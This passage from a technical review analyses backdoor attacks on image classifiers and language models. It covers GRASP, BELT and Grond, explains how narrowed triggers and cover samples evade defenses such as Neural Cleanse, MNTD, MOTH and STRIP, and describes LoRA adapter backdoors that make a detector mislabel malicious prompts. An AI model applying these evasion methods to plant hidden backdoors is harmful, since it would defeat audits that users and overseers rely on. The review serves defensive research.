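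An inversion usually starts from a random pattern and adjusts it in steps to lower the loss. The loss falls gradually over a wide area around a tolerant trigger, so many starting points lead to a working pattern. With a narrow trigger, the model's prediction changes within a short distance, so fewer starting points lead to the trigger, and a search that comes close can step over it. Smaller steps make this less likely, but they slow the search and make it more likely to settle on some other pattern. When Zhu and colleagues tried much smaller steps than usual, Neural Cleanse still had an AUC of only about 55% against BadNet with GRASP, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

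They support the argument with theorems about simplified cases. One shows that a search is more likely to reach the optimum of a function of one variable, made up of straight pieces, if the region around the optimum is wide. Another concerns the steepness of the model's output. Let x be a clean image, x′ the same image with the trigger, and x* a copy of x′ with noise on the trigger. Ordinary poisoning requires the model's answer to change between x and x′, and GRASP also requires it to change between x* and x′. If x* is closer to x′ than x is, the same change must happen over a shorter distance, so the output must be steeper.

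This reasoning guarantees a steep slope only in the direction of the noisy copy. GRASP adds different noise to each image to cover many directions, but no finite set of noisy copies covers them all. The theorems make the explanation plausible but don't prove that inversion must fail on a real network.

Zhu and colleagues added GRASP to seven attacks and tested four inversion methods on three datasets. The AUC fell in all 84 comparisons. For BadNet on CIFAR-10, it dropped from 79.9% to 54.7% with Neural Cleanse, but only from 91.8% to 80.2% with the Pixel method. They trained two backdoored models per attack for each combination of dataset and network design, so the consistent drop is better evidence than any single figure. Repairs based on inversion also failed. Retraining on a trigger recovered by the TABOR method changed BadNet's ASR by 97.5 percentage points without GRASP and by 1.5 points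 with it.

GRASP affected MNTD much less, since MNTD does not search for a trigger. On CIFAR-10 models with the DEFEAT attack, GRASP lowered MNTD's AUC from 69.2% to 66.0%. Zhu and colleagues also warn against making a backdoor too narrow. If the trigger tolerates less noise than ordinary objects do, a defender can disable it by adding a little noise to every incoming image, without changing the model's other answers.

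BELT's noise variant is essentially the same construction as GRASP, and both groups found that smaller alterations produce a narrower backdoor. BELT adds masking, which scored only slightly better than noise, and the momentum center loss, which GRASP lacks. Qiu and colleagues also test STRIP and SentiNet, two defenses that examine single images and that Zhu and colleagues did not try. Qiu and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues but not WaNet, Adap-Blend or GRASP. They compare BELT only with the four attacks it strengthens, so their results can't show whether it evades defenses better than the attacks most similar to it.

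Researchers have since used a similar construction in language models to help defenders. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes backdoors trained alongside "decoy" phrases, which share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest behavior. The decoys allow a stricter test of a detection method, because naming a decoy counts as a failure. The method examines the model's early layers instead of searching for an input that activates the backdoor. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 word pieces.

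## Results against seven defenses and evidence since publication

The claim that four attacks evade seven defenses is broader than the tests behind it. Qiu and colleagues tested only MOTH against all four attacks. They tested five other defenses against BadNet alone, and MNTD on a separate collection of backdoored models. They chose BadNet partly because its patch is practical in the real world and partly because many defenses work relatively well against it. The second reason makes sense because BELT can make a visible difference only where a defense catches the ordinary attack. But results for a small patch may not apply to a trigger like Blended's, which covers the whole image.

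The BadNet models were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 for GTSRB (a collection of German traffic signs) and an EfficientNet-B3 for TinyImageNet. The attacker altered 1% of the training images. For BELT, half of these were dirty samples and half were cover samples with a fifth of the patch masked. Qiu and colleagues report repeated training runs only for the MNTD test, so small differences between models in the other tests mean little.

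### Neural Cleanse and ABS

Qiu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times on each BadNet model and averaged the anomaly index. The average stayed below the alarm threshold of 2 for BadNet+ and BadNet++ on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the search easily recovered a fuzzy trigger from ordinary BadNet, but the patterns it recovered from the BELT models closely resembled those from a clean model.

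An average index below 2 doesn't rule out an alarm in some of the ten runs. Neural Cleanse also often flags clean models. Yang, Miller and Kesidis ran it five times on each of ten clean models per dataset in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025). It correctly cleared them in 72% of runs on CIFAR-10 and in only 10% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. A single model's index is therefore weak evidence, although the evidence is stronger because the BELT models passed on three datasets.

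The ABS result is clearer. Qiu and colleagues tested ABS on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with ten clean images per class. For ordinary BadNet models, it reconstructed triggers with success rates near 100%, well above its 88% threshold. For BELT models, the rates were far below the threshold and close to those for a clean model. ABS and Neural Cleanse both reconstruct triggers by optimization, so the two tests mostly confirm the same effect. Zhu and colleagues also found this effect with GRASP.

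### MNTD

To test MNTD, which gives suspicious models higher scores, Qiu and colleagues trained 256 CIFAR-10 models for each row of this table, and compared each backdoored group with the clean one:

| Models | ASR | Average score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 3.46 | – |
| Ordinary backdoor | 99.73% | 12.14 | 95.63% |
| BELT, data only | 85.27% | 7.34 | 75.81% |
| BELT with center loss | 95.44% | 7.55 | 77.61% |

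This is the best designed of the seven tests because the groups are large and the backdoored groups share the same architecture, backdoor settings and training settings. It is also the test where BELT most clearly falls short of evading detection, since both AUCs remain well above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Differences in backdoor strength probably explain little of the drop in the data-only group. A weaker backdoor could be easier to miss, but the models with the center loss had an ASR ten points higher and an AUC less than two points higher.

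The meta-classifier was trained on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models, and Qiu and colleagues don't report retraining it with BELT models included. Their test therefore doesn't show how well a defender who knew about BELT could do.

### MOTH and Fine-Pruning

The table gives the ASR that remained after MOTH had repaired each model:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no BELT | CIFAR-10, + | CIFAR-10, ++ | GTSRB, no BELT | GTSRB, + | GTSRB, ++ |
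|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 32.47% | 98.62% | 100.00% | 38.29% | 77.56% | 99.71% |
| Blended | 33.74% | 96.43% | 99.53% | 1.30% | 98.86% | 92.54% |
| ISSBA | 1.20% | 87.78% | 99.05% | 66.91% | 74.50% | 93.66% |
| IAD | 9.78% | 92.46% | 97.89% | 57.81% | 77.30% | 77.21% |

On CIFAR-10, BELT makes a large difference for every attack. For BadNet, MOTH's repair kept clean accuracy above 92% with and without BELT, but it removed much of the backdoor only in the model without BELT.

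The GTSRB results are harder to interpret because MOTH reduced clean accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in nine of the twelve models. The ordinary BadNet model's clean accuracy fell from 97.12% to 75.31%, and a defender would reject a repair like that even if it removed the backdoor completely. MOTH also worked poorly against ordinary ISSBA and IAD on this dataset, so BELT had less room to improve those attacks.

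The exclusivity scores predict these outcomes poorly. BELT raised ISSBA's score on CIFAR-10 only from 21.98% to 23.73%, yet the ASR left after MOTH rose from 1.20% to 87.78%. Blended+ scored 16.18%, lower than ordinary ISSBA, and kept an ASR of 96.43%. Either the score doesn't capture most of the narrowing that BELT causes, or BELT also protects these backdoors from MOTH in some other way.

Qiu and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to BadNet+ and BadNet++ on CIFAR-10. The ASR began to fall only when they had pruned 90% of the neurons, and by then the loss of clean accuracy was unacceptable. But their figure has no curve for ordinary BadNet, so it doesn't show whether BELT affected the result.

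Later results suggest that the ordinary attack might also have survived Fine-Pruning. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied Fine-Pruning to CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, ResNet-18. Afterward, BadNet still had an ASR of 71.71% and Blended had 99.99%. They had poisoned 5% of the training images, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an attack evidently doesn't need BELT to withstand Fine-Pruning.

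### STRIP and SentiNet

For STRIP, Qiu and colleagues measured the entropy of 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images with the trigger on CIFAR-10 models. The two groups' distributions were noticeably separated with ordinary BadNet but overlapped heavily with BadNet+ and BadNet++. Qiu and colleagues report only a graph of the distributions, not the share of triggered images that STRIP would miss at a fixed false-alarm rate.

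Qiu and colleagues also graphed the SentiNet result. They fitted the boundary between normal and suspicious images to the most extreme clean examples at each level of average confidence. The triggered images lay clearly beyond this boundary for ordinary BadNet, but they were mixed with the clean images for the BELT models.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that SentiNet fails here because it often cuts out only part of the patch. If so, a defender could try cutting out a somewhat larger region. They did not test this.

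### Adding noise to every image

On CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to every incoming image, which Zhu and colleagues had warned could disable a very narrow backdoor. At a standard deviation of 0.05, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the ASR of BadNet+ fell from 99.98% to 90.54%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.85% to 69.79%. BadNet++ followed the same trend, so noise badly damages the classifier before it disables the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues give no figures for ordinary BadNet, so the test doesn't show how much BELT reduced the backdoor's tolerance to noise.

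A backdoor can respond to a noisy patch but ignore one with a fifth of its pixels missing, partly because masking changes the patch more than the noise does. The patch has 108 pixel values, so the noise typically changes it by a Euclidean length of 0.05 × √108, or about 0.5. Masking a fifth of the patch replaces about 22 values. If the photograph shows through the gap, and the values in both the photograph and the patch are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the change has a length of about √(22/6), or 1.9, which is almost four times as large.

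How the change is spread across the patch also matters. Suppose the model recognized the trigger by adding up how well each pixel value matched it. Random noise would improve some matches and worsen others, and with this patch the total would typically change by less than 2%. Masking a fifth of the patch would remove about a fifth of the total. A backdoor that required 90% of the full total would activate on the noisy patch but not on the masked one. A real network is more complicated, but training pushes it toward similar behavior. The cover samples in this experiment had masked patches, so nothing in training penalized the model for responding to a complete but noisy patch.

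The same reasoning reconciles the noise test with the STRIP result, because blending two photographs changes the patch far more than this noise does. It also suggests that covering scattered pixels in every incoming image might disable the trigger, since this would imitate the cover samples more closely than noise does. Qiu and colleagues did not try this defense, which could greatly reduce clean accuracy.

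### Poisoned images in the data setting

Qiu and colleagues concede that when the attacker supplies only data, the poisoned images may stand out in the model's internal activations. This weakness affects BadNet+ and the other data-only versions, for which the attacker needs the least access.

Cover samples might help these versions a little, just as correctly labeled images helped Adap-Blend. But BELT lacks Adap-Blend's conflicting labels, so the model can still learn a strong and distinctive signal for the full patch. Testing against a defense that detects such outliers would show whether cover samples help.

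### Evidence since publication

A literature search in December 2026 found no independent test of BELT. Studies published since BELT provide only indirect evidence, from attacks that share some of its features.

One experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the idea behind cover samples. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a BadNet trigger meant to work on images of one class only. In a second version, they also put the trigger on about 50 images from other classes and kept the correct labels, matching the number of mislabeled images. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor and its target class in 94% of runs on the first version and 48% on the second, while the ASR stayed at about 92%. The extra images carried the full trigger, as in the attack by Tang and colleagues, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of damaged triggers.

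The same study also proposes a stronger defense, Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), which builds on an existing detector called MMBD. MMBD searches for an input that gives one class the largest possible lead over the others, and treats an unusually large lead as a sign of a backdoor. CSO penalizes inputs whose internal features resemble those of the class's ordinary images. Without those features, a class that isn't the attack's target loses most of its lead, while the target class keeps the part that comes from the trigger. CSO raised MMBD's detection rate for the second version of the attack from 40% to 70%. The combination also detected 98% of Adap-Blend backdoors, with false alarms on 4% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

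The Adap-Blend figure is limited evidence about BELT, because Adap-Blend makes a backdoor broader and BELT makes it narrower. MMBD has to find its input by optimization, and a narrower backdoor could make that search harder.

Another test by Yang and colleagues is relevant to BELT's center loss, which pulls the features of triggered images toward those of the target class. They chose "dog" as the target class and used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger, so that its features would overlap with those of real dogs. As they made the trigger more visible, the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 they measured between real dogs, but the detection rate fell only from 100% to 90%. Similar features alone may not be enough to hide a backdoor from CSO.

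TED-LaST, by Mo and colleagues, screens individual inputs without looking for a substitute trigger. At each layer, it ranks how close an image's activations are to those of other images in the predicted class. A cat image that the model classifies as an automobile usually takes a less direct path through these rankings than a real automobile image does. TED-LaST gives more weight to the layers that separate the classes best, and flags paths that are unusual for the predicted class.

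Mo and colleagues tested TED-LaST on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images with the Adap-Blend trigger. On CIFAR-10, 94.0% of the images it flagged were malicious, and its F1 score, which combines this precision with the share of malicious images caught, was 93.7%. STRIP's F1 score was 8.2%, which implies that it caught fewer than 5% of the malicious images. On GTSRB, TED-LaST's F1 score was 96.7%. TED-LaST also looks promising against BELT, because a BELT backdoor still has to move an image of a cat into the automobile class somewhere in the network, however precise its trigger is. TED-LaST needs correctly labeled clean images, 200 per class in these experiments.

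In the study with the Fine-Pruning results, Xu and colleagues looked for backdoors in a model's parameters. They measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to an image. In backdoored models, a few neurons reacted far more strongly than the rest, so a defender can target them for pruning or retraining. They tested 12 attacks, not including BELT, and each failed against at least one defense of this kind on CIFAR-10. FST, which retrains the model to shift its internal features, cut Adap-Blend's ASR from 99.67% to 1.19% and left clean accuracy at 90.91%. But three of the nine repair methods, including Fine-Pruning, left Adap-Blend's ASR above 95%.

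Their results for WaNet may be more informative about BELT, because WaNet's published design also uses correctly labeled images with altered triggers. All nine repair methods reduced WaNet's ASR to below 5%, so a backdoor that responds narrowly to its trigger evidently isn't always hard to remove. But WaNet warps the whole image, while BadNet+ adds a patch, so a BELT model might store its backdoor differently.

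These defenses don't stop every attack. Xu and colleagues also designed an attack, Grond, which repeatedly weakens the most suspicious neurons during training so that the backdoor spreads across many others. With 5% of the training images poisoned, Grond's ASR averaged more than 91% after the four pruning methods and more than 93% after the five fine-tuning methods.

### Near-copies of triggers in language models

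Qiu and colleagues tested BELT only on image classifiers. In a language model, a near-copy of a trigger is a similar phrase, and it is less obvious which phrases count as similar. Lelle (2026) studied this without cover samples in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that adapts a language model to a task, and people share these files online. Lelle trained adapters that made a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, detect malicious prompts, and added a backdoor that made it label them as harmless.

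The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. With 50 poisoned examples, the backdoor also responded to 96% of malicious prompts that cited a section of a different RFC. For citations of other authorities, such as ISO and NIST, the rate was only 17%, even when the citations had the same form. The model had mostly learned to react to "RFC" followed by a number.

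This tolerance helped a defender who tried a list of possible triggers. Lelle's detector separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones when the list included other RFC citations, even without the exact trigger. When the list had no RFC citations, the detector's AUC fell to between 0.91 and 0.93.

How far a backdoor generalized also depended on the trigger and the model. A backdoor with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" responded to some rewordings of it but to none of the other kinds of phrase Lelle tried. With the original trigger, a small Llama model reacted to almost any prefix that began with "per". So a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which near-copies to try, even when the attacker has done nothing to suppress them.
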